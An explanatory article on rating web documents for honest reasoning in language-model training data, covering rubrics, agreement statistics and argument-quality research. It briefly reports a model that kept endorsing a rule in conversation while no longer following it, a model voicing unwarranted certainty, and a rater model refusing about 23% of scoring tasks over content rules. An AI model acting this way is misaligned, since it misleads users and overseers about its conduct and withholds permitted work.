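# Scoring documents for honest reasoning: cited evidence, hedging and fair treatment of opposing views

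## What scoring a document for honest reasoning involves

Scoring a document for honest reasoning means rating it for signs of epistemic virtue, the habits of reasoning that help people reach and share true beliefs. A person or language model judges how well the text supports its claims with evidence, whether it admits doubt where warranted, and how fairly it treats people who disagree. Teachers and journal referees have long done something similar. The newer use comes from developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They already score billions of web pages for other qualities, such as educational value, and use the scores to decide which pages a model learns from. They could do the same for honest reasoning, in the hope that a model trained on more carefully argued text would be more honest about what it knows.

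### The stages of training

A language model learns in stages, and the first, pretraining, uses nearly all of the text. The model trains on a very large body of general writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) well. Most of its knowledge of the world comes from this stage, as does its familiarity with the many ways people write. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every step of training an open model, including pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

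Midtraining is the short final part of pretraining, when the model trains on text the developer has selected for a purpose. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, much of it code, mathematics and questions with answers. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), the term has no precise or generally accepted definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and posttraining that is shorter than the first and longer than the second.

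Post-training then turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers give the model conversations to imitate, train it to prefer better answers to worse ones, and often reward it for solutions that a program verifies as correct. A model that would have continued a forum argument as readily as a textbook chapter then answers questions in a fairly consistent voice.

Developers score documents because the raw supply is huge and much of it is poor. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages used in many training sets, at around 250 billion pages, growing by 3 to 5 billion each month. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of selection by training small models of identical design on equal amounts of text, some on ordinary filtered web pages and some on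 pages that scored high for educational value. The educational pages raised the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%.

The method can be used for more than exam results. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) scored a corpus of 500 billion tokens for safety, from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). They used the scores to choose pages, had another model write short moral reflections on them, and pretrained on the pages and reflections together.

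### The usual procedure

Albalak and colleagues split every data selection method into a function that scores each document and a rule that turns the score into a decision, such as how many copies of the document to include. The best-known scoring method comes from Penedo and colleagues. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) call it the dominant approach since 2024 but object that it combines several qualities into one score.

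Scoring starts with a rubric, the written instructions a rater uses to decide which score to give and why. Penedo and colleagues wrote one for educational value that runs from 0 to 5 and adds a point for each condition a page meets. The first point is for some basic information on an educational topic, the third for material suitable for a school curriculum, and the fifth for outstanding teaching text. They found that adding up points worked better than asking for a single overall grade. They also told the rater to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages such as the abstracts of research papers. A rubric for honest reasoning would be even more likely to favour such pages, since research papers are full of citations and cautious phrases.

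Next, a large model applies the rubric to a sample. Penedo and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, rate 460,000 pages and justify each score in up to 100 words. Checking the rater first is sensible. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) used the model and prompt that did best on 100 test texts, half of them labelled by hand and half translated from English with their existing scores.

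Developers use the large model to rate only a sample because of the price. *LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that rating all of the educational collection with a commercial model would cost about 46 million US dollars. So developers train a small model to copy the ratings. Penedo and colleagues took an existing model that converts a text into a list of numbers, left it unchanged, and fitted a linear formula from those numbers to the scores, using 410,000 of the rated pages. On the other 50,000 pages, the small model reached an F1 of 82% at picking out pages that Llama had scored 3 or more. F1 combines the share of the picked pages that were correct with the share of the qualifying pages that were picked. Because the 82% measures only agreement with Llama's ratings, a mistake that Llama made consistently would pass into the small model without lowering the figure.

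The small model then scores the whole corpus, which took 6,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor for 15 trillion tokens. Some shortcuts at this stage would harm scores for honest reasoning more than scores for educational value. In the German project *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), the large rater read up to 4,096 tokens of each page, but the small scorers read only the first 1,024. That is probably enough to recognise a chemistry lesson, but lists of sources and admissions of weakness tend to come at the end of a page. The project also trained a separate small scorer for each of three qualities (coherence, information value and educational quality), and the same approach could work for separate signs of honest reasoning.

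The last step is deciding how to use the scores. Filtering drops every document below a threshold. With a minimum score of 3, Penedo and colleagues cut 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. Upweighting makes some documents appear in training more often than they occur naturally. In an example from Ettinger and colleagues, the lowest-scoring 40% of documents are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times each, the maximum their recipe allowed. They ranked web pages within each of 24 topics instead of across the whole web, a precaution against scores changing the mix of topics in the corpus. The educational scorer favoured pages on education, history and politics over entertainment and travel, and a scorer that rewards citations would very likely favour science over cookery, even if the cookery pages were just as honest.

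### Three signals, and a passage scored for them

A signal is a visible feature of a text that a rater takes as a sign of an epistemic virtue. Cited evidence is a source the text points to, such as a study, a record or a named witness, that a reader could in principle check. Hedging means expressing less confidence in a claim through a word or phrase such as "probably" or "one small study suggests". Treatment of opposing views covers whether the text mentions people who disagree, states their position in terms they would accept, and answers it. Theorists of argument have much longer lists of what makes reasoning good, but these three signals are comparatively easy to identify in a text.

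*Polistemics* (2026) tests how well language models pass on political information. Its rubric takes marks off for false certainty, where an answer claims more than its source material supports, and equally for false uncertainty, where the material is clear but the answer hedges anyway. Its yes-or-no items on impartiality include whether the answer praises or criticises a party's stance, adds charged language, or presents a party's opinion as fact. The judges only describe what is in each answer, and a formula then turns their responses into marks. Unlike raters of web pages, they have the source material to compare each answer against.

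Here is an invented passage on a health claim:

> Beetroot juice probably eases night-time leg cramps in older people. In a 2019 trial at a Leeds clinic, 64 patients who drank a glass every evening had about two fewer cramps a week than patients on a placebo drink. The trial ran for only six weeks, so nobody knows whether the benefit lasts. Some doctors think the extra fluid eases the cramps, not the beetroot. Everyone over 60 should have a glass before bed.

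Suppose that the rubric, also invented, gives one mark for each of three conditions per signal.

| Signal | Conditions, one mark each | Words that earned a mark | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited evidence | Points to evidence; reports what it showed; gives enough detail to find it | "In a 2019 trial at a Leeds clinic"; "about two fewer cramps a week than patients on a placebo drink" | 2 of 3 |
| Hedging | Lowers confidence where evidence is thin; gives the reason for doubt; leaves no claim stronger than its evidence | "probably"; "only six weeks, so nobody knows whether the benefit lasts" | 2 of 3 |
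| Opposing views | Mentions a rival view; gives the grounds for it; answers it from evidence | "Some doctors think the extra fluid does the work" | 1 of 3 |

The document loses a mark for evidence because it names no author or journal. It loses another for hedging because the final sentence generalizes from 64 patients with cramps to everyone over 60. It gives no grounds for the rival view and doesn't answer it, although the second sentence contains an answer. The placebo group also had an extra drink, so fluid alone would not explain the difference. A generous rater might give a mark for that, while a strict one might doubt whether a rival explanation counts as an opposing view.

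### Register, kappa and calibration

Register is the style of language that goes with a setting, such as academic, journalistic or conversational. The beetroot passage is in the register of a newspaper health column. An academic version of its second and third sentences might read: "A six-week placebo-controlled trial (n = 64) indicated a reduction of approximately two nocturnal cramps per week; long-term efficacy remains unestablished." Both versions give the same evidence and express the same doubt, so a rater who scores the academic one higher is rewarding register.

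Kappa measures how far raters agree after removing the agreement that chance would produce. Suppose two raters each decide whether a page cites evidence, and they give the same answer on 80% of pages. If each answers "yes" half the time, they would match on 50% of pages by tossing coins. Kappa divides the agreement gained over chance by the most they could have gained:

κ = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6

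A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters most when one answer is rare. If both raters say "no" on 90% of pages, they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so a raw agreement of 80% gives a kappa of about −0.11, slightly worse than chance. For scores on a scale, such as 0 to 3, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts a three-point gap as a more serious disagreement than a one-point gap.

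Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often claims turn out true. If someone is well calibrated, 80% of the claims they make at 80% confidence are true. Calibration is measured over many claims, so nobody can judge it from a single passage. If an article says beetroot juice "probably" works and the juice turns out to be useless, the "probably" may still have been reasonable. A rater with one document can check only whether the hedging suits the evidence on the page. Good calibration also doesn't require the ability to tell true claims from false ones. If 60% of a set of claims are true, a speaker who gives every claim 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

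Confidence given as a number can differ from the confidence expressed in words. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) describes a model that reports 70% confidence on 50 questions and gets exactly 35 right, so its numbers are perfectly calibrated, but its sentences to the user express no doubt.

### Two questions that need different evidence

The score may not measure honest reasoning. A rater who sees only the passage will award two marks for the beetroot trial, which does not exist. High agreement between raters would not help, since two raters can agree perfectly in rewarding a made-up citation. The useful evidence is whether high-scoring texts are more often accurate, and whether the marks stay the same when a writer changes the register but not the reasoning.

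The other question is whether a model trained on high-scoring text becomes more honest, which has to be measured on the model rather than the documents. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, define epistemic honesty as a disposition to assert what one has grounds for, qualify what is uncertain and withhold what one does not know. A model can be right most of the time and still lack this disposition. They asked each model 3,000 questions that it should not be able to answer reliably, such as questions about invented entities or events after its training data ended, and sorted the replies into refusals, hedged answers, unhedged correct answers and unhedged wrong answers.

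If a model gives 30 refusals, 20 hedged answers, 10 unhedged correct answers and 40 unhedged wrong ones out of 100, its score for restraint is the share of refusals and hedges, 0.50, and its score for avoiding unhedged falsehoods is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. A third score compares the model's stated confidence with its correctness on its unhedged answers. Across the 14 models in the main analysis, the combined score ranged from 0.31 to 0.81, even though the models were almost perfect at finding facts in a supplied document. A model that refused everything would get full marks for restraint and for avoiding falsehoods, so the measure needs a companion test on questions that the model can answer.

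Training text can change a model's behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) cut a model's misaligned choices from 45% to 9% by adding about 1% synthetic documents on well-behaved AI to its training text. But such effects may be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) midtrained a model on documents about ship dispatchers who follow a charter of rules even when breaking it would pay better. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit pointed to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the team replaced 164 of those examples with ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13%, although in conversation the model could still recall the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. A model midtrained on well-cited,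 well-hedged pages could similarly learn to describe careful reasoning without doing it, so its replies to questions it cannot answer are better evidence of honest reasoning than its opinions about honesty.

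## How theories of argument define good reasoning on the page

Theorists have been listing the qualities of a good argument since Aristotle. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, surveyed the main theories and existing software for grading essays and debate posts, and merged them into one taxonomy of argument quality. It has an overall rating, three main dimensions and eleven sub-dimensions. Researchers still use it. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, reworded the sub-dimensions as questions about which of two arguments is better and used them to prompt 12 language models.

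### Cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness

An argument gives reasons, called premises, for a conclusion. Its logical quality, or cogency, depends on whether the premises are believable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. Its effectiveness is how well it persuades the audience, and its reasonableness is how much it helps settle the disagreement in a way the audience can accept.

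Wachsmuth and colleagues illustrate the difference with an argument against the death penalty: everyone has a right to life, murderers included, and an execution violates that right. The conclusion seems to follow and the language is clear. But some readers would reject the first premise, especially if a particular case had upset them, and others might think a different argument mattered more. The argument also doesn't address the view that murderers forfeit the right, which some defenders of the death penalty hold.

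The table paraphrases their definitions. The last column, which is not theirs, gives the signals that bear on each sub-dimension.

| Main dimension | Sub-dimension | Requirement | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cogency | Local acceptability | Each premise is rationally worthy of belief | Cited evidence |
| | Local relevance | Each premise counts for or against the conclusion | |
| | Local sufficiency | The premises together make it rational to draw the conclusion | Cited evidence, hedging |
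| Effectiveness | Credibility | The presentation makes the author worthy of belief | Cited evidence, hedging |
| | Emotional appeal | The emotions it creates make the audience more open to the arguments | |
| | Clarity | The language is correct, mostly unambiguous and no more complex than necessary | Hedging |
| | Appropriateness | The style supports credibility and emotion and is in proportion to the issue | Hedging |
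| | Arrangement | The issue, arguments and conclusion come in the right order | |
| Reasonableness | Global acceptability | The audience accepts the arguments as worth considering, and the way the author states them | Opposing views |
| | Global relevance | The argument helps people reach a conclusion on the issue | |
| | Global sufficiency | The author adequately rebuts the counter-arguments that one could anticipate | Opposing views |

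No sub-dimension requires a premise to be true. Theorists of everyday argument replaced truth with acceptability because the truth is often unclear, but this change makes the rating depend on what the rater already believes. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen et al., 2024) gives two versions of the instruction for local acceptability. Experts were to accept a premise if they rationally thought it true or saw no reason to deny that it might be. Students essentially had to judge whether the reasons "could be true". A false claim that the rater has never heard questioned would pass under either version.

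### Where the three signals fall

Cited evidence belongs partly to logic and partly to rhetoric. Citing a study can make a premise more believable, but it can also make the author look well read. Wachsmuth and colleagues classified one program, which scores the evidence in student essays, under logic. They classified another, which checks whether public comments on proposed laws include testimony or references, under rhetoric.

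Hedging has no sub-dimension of its own. The nearest is local sufficiency, because a weaker conclusion needs less support. For example, one small trial may be enough to support "beetroot juice probably eases cramps" but not "beetroot juice eases cramps". However, Wachsmuth and colleagues list vagueness as a major threat to clarity, so a rater in a hurry could mark down "may help some patients" even when that is exactly what the evidence supports.

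Treatment of opposing views fits best under global sufficiency. The philosopher J. Anthony Blair pointed out that an argument could face infinitely many objections, so no author can answer them all. Wachsmuth and colleagues therefore adopted a looser standard from T. Edward Damer, which requires an author to rebut only the objections that can be anticipated. Three experts rated 304 arguments from online debate sites on a scale of 1 (low) to 3 (high). The majority score for global sufficiency was 1 for 231 arguments, 2 for 72 and 3 for one.

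That text argues against a ban on plastic water bottles. Its author answers the pollution objection by pointing to compostable bottles, and ends with two web addresses. The text received the top majority score on 14 of the 15 dimensions, all except emotional appeal. Yet the author states, without evidence or qualification, that a ban "would greatly hurt an already struggling economy", and never says which claims the web addresses support. So a text can score close to the maximum under this taxonomy without expressing any doubt.

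### Effectiveness is not a virtue of honesty

A score for honest reasoning should leave out the dimension of effectiveness. An argument is effective if it persuades its audience, whether or not the conclusion is true or the author believes it. A good pitch for a fraudulent investment is highly effective. Wachsmuth and colleagues cite an old question about whether a strong argument is one that persuades its audience or one that deserves to, and only the second meaning is relevant to epistemic virtue.

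In practice, raters don't separate cogency from effectiveness very well. Experts' ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean that the scores rose and fell in perfect step. Sound arguments may really persuade experts, or raters may form a general impression of a text and let it affect every score. We can't tell which from the ratings alone. If the general impression is the cause, deleting effectiveness from a rubric would not remove persuasiveness from the scores.

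Overall argument quality is a poor substitute for honest reasoning, because effectiveness also correlated at 0.81 with the overall rating. A developer who upweighted text by overall quality would be choosing persuasive text to a considerable extent.

A long rubric probably makes the blurring between dimensions worse. When Lauscher, Ng and colleagues (2020) prepared to rate 5,285 texts from question-and-answer sites, debate forums and restaurant reviews for *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic*, their trained linguists had trouble telling the 15 dimensions apart. The team cut the scheme to the three main dimensions and an overall score, and kept the sub-dimensions as questions to guide the rater. Even experts agree only moderately on most of the original dimensions, so a rubric for honest reasoning should have few items, all clearly distinct.

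### Integrative complexity

Psychologists have a different scheme, which leaves out persuasion and focuses on how a writer handles multiple points of view. Suedfeld, Tetlock and Streufert (1992) describe its two components in *Conceptual/integrative complexity*. Differentiation means seeing several dimensions of an issue or taking several perspectives on it. Integration means connecting them, for instance by weighing a trade-off, so it requires differentiation.

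Raters score a passage from 1 to 7. *The conceptual/integrative complexity scoring manual* (Baker-Brown and colleagues, 1992) defines the odd scores and treats the even ones as transitions. For example, a writer who wants to close a high street to cars scores 1 if they neither recognise different considerations nor connect them: "Closing the street is the only sensible policy, and drivers who object are selfish." At 3 the writer recognises at least two considerations but doesn't connect them: "The street would be safer, but shopkeepers are right that some customers come by car." At 5 the writer connects them, perhaps by proposing to allow traffic after six because shops lose least trade then. At 7 the writer gives a general principle that explains how the considerations interact, perhaps that safety and trade conflict only where most customers drive, and uses it to work out which towns should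 close their streets.

The integrative complexity scale measures the structure of someone's thinking about an issue, not their conclusions. *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance* (Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock, 2003) explains that a phrase such as "on the other hand" can alert a rater to a possible score of 3, and "everyone agrees" to a possible 1, but neither phrase is necessary or sufficient for the score. The scale is a good precedent for a rubric about honest reasoning, but it takes time to learn, as raters train in workshops that last up to two weeks.

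Automating this scoring has proved difficult. Robertson, Aiello and Quercia (2019), in *The Language of Dialogue Is Complex*, trained programs on the vocabulary and grammar of 639 hand-scored passages. On the official 30-passage test for human raters, the best program scored about half correctly. No program correctly scored any of the five passages above 4, the range in which the writer explicitly connects the views. Five passages is a small sample, but when the team ran the best program on Reddit comments, its higher-scoring examples included a reply that opens with "Nonsense" and argues for a single view.

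*Validating Automated Integrative Complexity* gives more favourable evidence, finding that a program called AutoIC could distinguish fourteen classic works of philosophy from a large sample that included writing by lay people. But philosophers also write in a distinctive register, so this test alone doesn't show that the program was detecting complexity. Style seems to have a modest influence on human raters. Suedfeld, Tetlock and Streufert report that scores rose with text length, sentence length and the number of long words, but that these explained only a small part of the variation.

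A high score does not guarantee good judgement. In a study of debates before the American Civil War, moderates who opposed slavery but wanted to preserve the Union scored higher than radical abolitionists or supporters of slavery. The psychologist Philip Tetlock attributes such results to conflicting values. The moderates cared about two things they could not fully have together, so they had to reason about the trade-off. He offers this as an account of how people think, not as a ranking of who was right. A developer who selected text by this score would still have favoured the moderates over the abolitionists.

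### DISCERN

DISCERN is a questionnaire designed to help patients and professionals judge leaflets and other written information about medical treatments. It matches the three signals more closely than the other schemes do. According to *The DISCERN Handbook* (Charnock, 1998), a panel that included doctors, patients' representatives and a journalist developed it from leaflets on heart attack, endometriosis and chronic fatigue syndrome, three conditions for which the evidence varied in strength. It has 15 questions, each scored from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), and a final overall rating.

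In the *DISCERN* questionnaire, question 4 covers sources. A leaflet earns a 5 if a reader can follow references in the text to full details at the end, and a middling score if it has only the references or only the details. Question 6 covers balance. Under the questionnaire's hints, raters should look for a range of sources and be wary of a publication that relies on single cases or uses alarming language. Question 8 covers uncertainty, and raters look for mention of gaps in knowledge or disagreements between experts.

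The panel deliberately left out layout and readability because a well-presented leaflet may still be uninformative or wrong. Charnock also tells raters to ignore what they know about the author, since respected doctors and charities can produce poor leaflets. Both rules would help in scoring web pages. She also requires raters to use the whole questionnaire rather than single questions, so any testing of DISCERN doesn't carry over to a rubric that borrows only questions 4, 6 and 8.

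### What a citation or a hedge can hide

Charnock acknowledges that DISCERN cannot show whether a leaflet is true, because that would require checking other sources. She adds that a high mark on question 4 shows only that the author made the sources explicit, so a leaflet with one properly linked reference can get a 5.

A citation can still fail in several ways. The source may not exist, like the Leeds trial of beetroot juice, or it may have found something else. Its finding may also be narrower than the claim, as when a writer cites a study of mice for a claim about people. A rater who sees only the page can catch the last problem only if the writer reports what the study did. This is a reason to give more credit for describing the evidence than for naming a source.

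A lack of citations can also mislead. A mechanic who explains how she fixed a gearbox, and what she tried first, gives good evidence without citing anybody. DISCERN doesn't count the author as a source, which makes sense for medical leaflets, but the same rule would lower the scores of much honest first-hand writing on the open web.

Whether a hedge is appropriate depends on the evidence. "Smoking probably causes lung cancer" is more cautious than "smoking causes lung cancer", but it is worse because the evidence is overwhelming. A writer can also add a hedge without weakening the claim, as when an advertiser promises a miracle and adds "results may vary" at the bottom.

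A text can express uncertainty clearly without words like "probably" or "perhaps". One of Charnock's examples of a 5 on uncertainty states that a minority of women will have side-effects, and that it is not always possible to know who they are until treatment has begun. From this, a reader learns what doctors know and what they don't.

Under question 8, a leaflet that mentions no uncertainty gets a 1. That is reasonable for medical treatments, since doctors can seldom be sure who will benefit, but it would wrongly penalise a page on long division, where there is no uncertainty to mention. A rubric for web pages should also penalise needless doubt, as the one in *Polistemics* does.

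### The false-balance objection

Fair treatment of opposing views is the hardest signal to score, because giving each side equal space can mislead. Suppose an article about whether the measles vaccine causes autism gives five paragraphs to a campaigner who says it does and five to a paediatrician who says it doesn't, and draws no conclusion. Large studies have found no higher rate of autism among vaccinated children than among unvaccinated ones, but a reader could take the equal space to mean that the evidence is evenly split. A developer who upweighted such articles might teach a model that the question is open.

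Integrative complexity is open to this objection. In Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock's definition, differentiation requires a passage to refer to at least two viewpoints or characteristics that the writer sees as legitimate. A writer who considers the campaigner's view and rejects it outright could score lower than one who agrees, without much thought, that both sides have a point.

The natural reply is to score how a writer handles an objection and ignore how much space it gets. A second article might spend nine paragraphs on the vaccine studies and one on the best reason for worry, which is that signs of autism often become noticeable at around the age when children have the injection. If the author explains that the same signs appear at the same age in unvaccinated children, the article deserves a high score despite the nine-to-one split. The first article deserves a middling score at most,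 because its author reports two positions and tests neither.

Existing schemes already work this way to some extent. Global sufficiency concerns rebuttal and doesn't require a set amount of space for it. Charnock allows a leaflet on a single treatment to rate well for balance if the author makes the focus clear, acknowledges that other treatments may exist and uses a range of evidence.

To judge whether a document answers the strongest objection, a rater needs to know which objection that is. A writer can refute a weak one instead, and a rater who doesn't know the subject may be impressed. According to *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2020), some qualities of an argument, such as its arrangement, are likely to show in the language, while acceptability depends on knowledge of the topic. Judging whether a rebuttal is adequate surely needs that knowledge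 too. People who believe the moon landings were faked spend much of their time answering objections, and some describe the official account quite accurately. A rater who checks only that an objection gets an answer would score them well.

Scoring each page separately also can't prevent false balance across a whole corpus. If the best-argued pages for and against a fringe view both reach the top band, a recipe such as Olmo 3's could include seven copies of each. The model would then train on both pages equally often, though neither page contains false balance. A developer would need another safeguard, such as checking how the upweighted pages divide on questions the evidence has settled.

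### A draft rubric

The rubric below has one item for each signal. Each item describes what a passage does for the reader, so a mechanic's blog post and a journal article can both score high.

| Item | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence: how well does the support fit the claims? | The main claims rest on assertion, or the evidence has no bearing on them | The evidence bears on the main claims, but it supports something narrower, or readers can't tell what it showed or how to check it | Readers can see what the evidence showed, why it supports the main claims and how they could check it. First-hand observation and worked calculation count |
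| Confidence: does the certainty follow the evidence? | The writer is equally sure, or equally doubtful, about everything regardless of support | Confidence mostly follows the evidence, but at least one main claim is clearly too firm or too timid | Strong claims have strong support, well-supported claims are plain, and readers learn what any doubt is about |
| Opposing views: what does the writer do with the best objection? | The writer ignores or distorts a serious objection that an informed reader would raise | The writer states a serious objection fairly but leaves it unanswered, or answers only a weaker one | The writer states the strongest objection in terms its supporters would accept, then answers it from evidence or changes the claim to meet it |

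Raters should also ignore length, vocabulary, formatting and the amount of space each side gets. They should mark the third item "not applicable" when no informed reader would raise a serious objection. Otherwise a page of multiplication tables would score low, and pages with invented opponents would score higher. For each score, raters should quote the words that decided it, so that others can check whether they were responding to the reasoning or to a phrase. The three scores should stay separate, because in a single total, many references could make up for a contemptuous account of the other side.

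The bottled-water text, which the experts rated highly, does much worse here. It gets a low score for confidence because the author is equally certain about the economy, compostable bottles and the safety of tap water. It gets a low or perhaps a middle score for evidence, depending on how much credit the rater gives for two web addresses that the author never connects to a claim. It gets a middle score for its treatment of opposing views because the author addresses the pollution objection but gives no evidence that compostable bottles would solve the problem.

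## Annotation studies: how far raters agree on these qualities

A rubric is useful only if different raters who apply it to the same page give similar scores. Researchers test this in annotation studies, in which several people or language models rate the same texts independently. Many of them report Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles any number of raters and works for scales as well as yes-or-no labels:

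α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. A negative alpha means that raters disagree systematically, for instance when one tends to score high where the other scores low. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended relying on ratings only when alpha is at least 0.8, and drawing only tentative conclusions when it is between about 0.67 and 0.8.

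### Experts, students and crowds

The three experts who rated 304 online debate arguments for Wachsmuth and colleagues fell far short of that standard, even though the team had picked them from seven candidates because they agreed well in a pilot. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues calculated the experts' alphas, then asked 108 undergraduates to rate ten arguments each using simpler definitions. The results below cover the qualities closest to honest reasoning, the main dimensions and the overall rating.

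| Quality | Experts' alpha | Students' alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Local acceptability (believable premises) | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Local sufficiency (enough support for the conclusion) | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Effectiveness | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Credibility | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Reasonableness | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Global sufficiency (rebuts the obvious objections) | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Overall quality | 0.44 | 0.41 |

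The students' agreement figures are inflated because, for the 163 arguments with more than three student ratings, the team kept only the three that agreed best. Across all the qualities, the alpha between students and experts was only 0.25. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues attributed the low agreement to the subjectivity of the task and the fine detail of the taxonomy.

Global sufficiency, the quality closest to fair treatment of opposing views, has a very low alpha even though all three experts gave the same score on 136 arguments, more than for any other quality. Most of the arguments got the lowest score, so raters would often have matched by chance, which alpha corrects for. The experts could readily agree that a typical debate post ignores its opponents. They agreed much less about which posts did better, and a developer would want to upweight those posts.

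Lauscher and colleagues had already tried to raise agreement with their shortened, four-score version of the taxonomy. After 13 pilot studies, they averaged the votes of ten crowd workers per text. On 200 of the same debate arguments, agreement between these averages and the original experts ranged from 0.46 to 0.55, depending on the dimension, compared with 0.13 to 0.43 in an earlier crowd study.

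The gain did not carry over evenly to new texts. The team's trained linguists and the crowd both rated 1,138 posts, with these alphas between the two groups' averages:

| Source of the texts | Texts | Cogency | Effectiveness | Reasonableness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer site | 500 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Restaurant reviews | 100 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
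| Debate forums | 538 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

Lauscher and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of judging a text depends heavily on its type. They say reviews are hard to judge because they rest on personal experience ("my meal was delicious"), but they don't offer a similar explanation for debate forums. A web corpus contains all three types of writing and many others, so agreement measured on one type is a poor predictor of agreement on the others.

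Irony was a frequent cause of disagreement. One post defends state censorship by arguing that without it people might challenge "Our Leader's beliefs", and adds that firing squads would be unnecessary if everyone just believed what he said. Three linguists scored its effectiveness 1, 5 and 2 out of 5. The one who gave it 1 had taken it literally, while the one who gave it 5 thought the irony strengthened the point. A rater scoring such a post for its treatment of opposing views would first have to decide whether it was ironic.

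### Language models as raters

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues also gave the 304 arguments to two language models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. They ran each prompt at least three times and treated the runs as separate raters. The alpha between runs was 0.73 to 0.78 for GPT-3.5. For PaLM 2 it was 0.98 or 0.99, but 0.76 to 0.78 when the prompt also asked for an explanation. These figures measure how consistent each model is with itself, so comparing them with the 0.40 between three experts is misleading. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that repeated runs behave like different people.

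Comparing the models with people was a harder test, although the team used only arguments that all three experts, or all three students, had scored the same, which were probably the easier cases. PaLM 2 agreed most with the human scores, with alphas of up to 0.71 for appropriateness of style and global relevance. GPT-3.5 disagreed systematically with the experts on local and global sufficiency, two of the qualities that matter most for honest reasoning.

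PaLM 2 also failed to score about 23% of cases, mostly because content rules blocked arguments that discussed pornography or contained offensive statements. If a developer used such a rater and dropped every unscored page, the corpus would lose careful writing on grim subjects along with abusive text.

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues suggest using models as extra raters alongside people, because adding five PaLM 2 runs to the experts' scores raised alpha from 0.40 to 0.50. But adding a single run lowered it to 0.37. With five runs and three experts, ten of the 28 pairs of raters compare PaLM 2 with itself, so alpha would tend to rise even if the model could not judge arguments. Similarly, one GPT-3.5 run with the students' definitions lowered the experts' alpha to 0.30, while five runs raised it to 0.42.

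### Comparing arguments in pairs

Some disagreement comes from the scale, since one rater's 2 may be another's 3. Raters can avoid this problem by looking at two arguments and choosing the better one. A statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, then turns many such choices into a score for each argument. It gives argument *i* a positive strength γᵢ, and the probability that *i* beats *j* is

P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

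Suppose raters compare three posts about school uniforms. Post X reports attendance figures from several schools, post Y describes the writer's own school, and post Z only insults head teachers. Each pair gets 15 comparisons. X beats Y 10 times, Y beats Z 10 times, and X beats Z 12 times. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit these results exactly:

- X against Y: 4 / (4 + 2) = 10/15
- Y against Z: 2 / (2 + 1) = 10/15
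- X against Z: 4 / (4 + 1) = 12/15

Only the ratios matter, so 8, 4 and 2 would fit just as well. Real choices rarely fit exactly, so a program searches for the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. Raters don't need to compare every pair. If nobody had compared X with Z, the other two results would still imply that X beats Z 80% of the time. However, the model assumes that quality lies on a single scale. If raters preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, no set of strengths could reproduce their choices.

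Ocampo and colleagues used this method to test 12 open models against crowd workers. The 1,271 arguments, on 20 topics, came from a collection by Gienapp and colleagues (2020). Crowd workers had compared 13,952 pairs of them for logic, rhetoric and dialectic, which correspond to cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness. For each pair, a model answered "A", "B" or "Tie". The team took the majority answer from three runs and counted a tie as one win for each argument.

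The best model was Meta's Llama-70B, which first saw three example comparisons on the same topic. It gave the crowd worker's answer on 53% of pairs. Ocampo and colleagues report a kappa of 0.493 for it, which they call moderate. However, they also report kappas of 0.41 to 0.44 for a baseline that always answers "A". That baseline would score exactly 0 on the standard formula, because its agreement with the crowd is no better than chance, so the published kappas are not on the usual scale. The crowd chose A on about 47% of pairs and B on about 40%. If Llama used the three answers in the same proportions, its standard kappa would be about 0.2.

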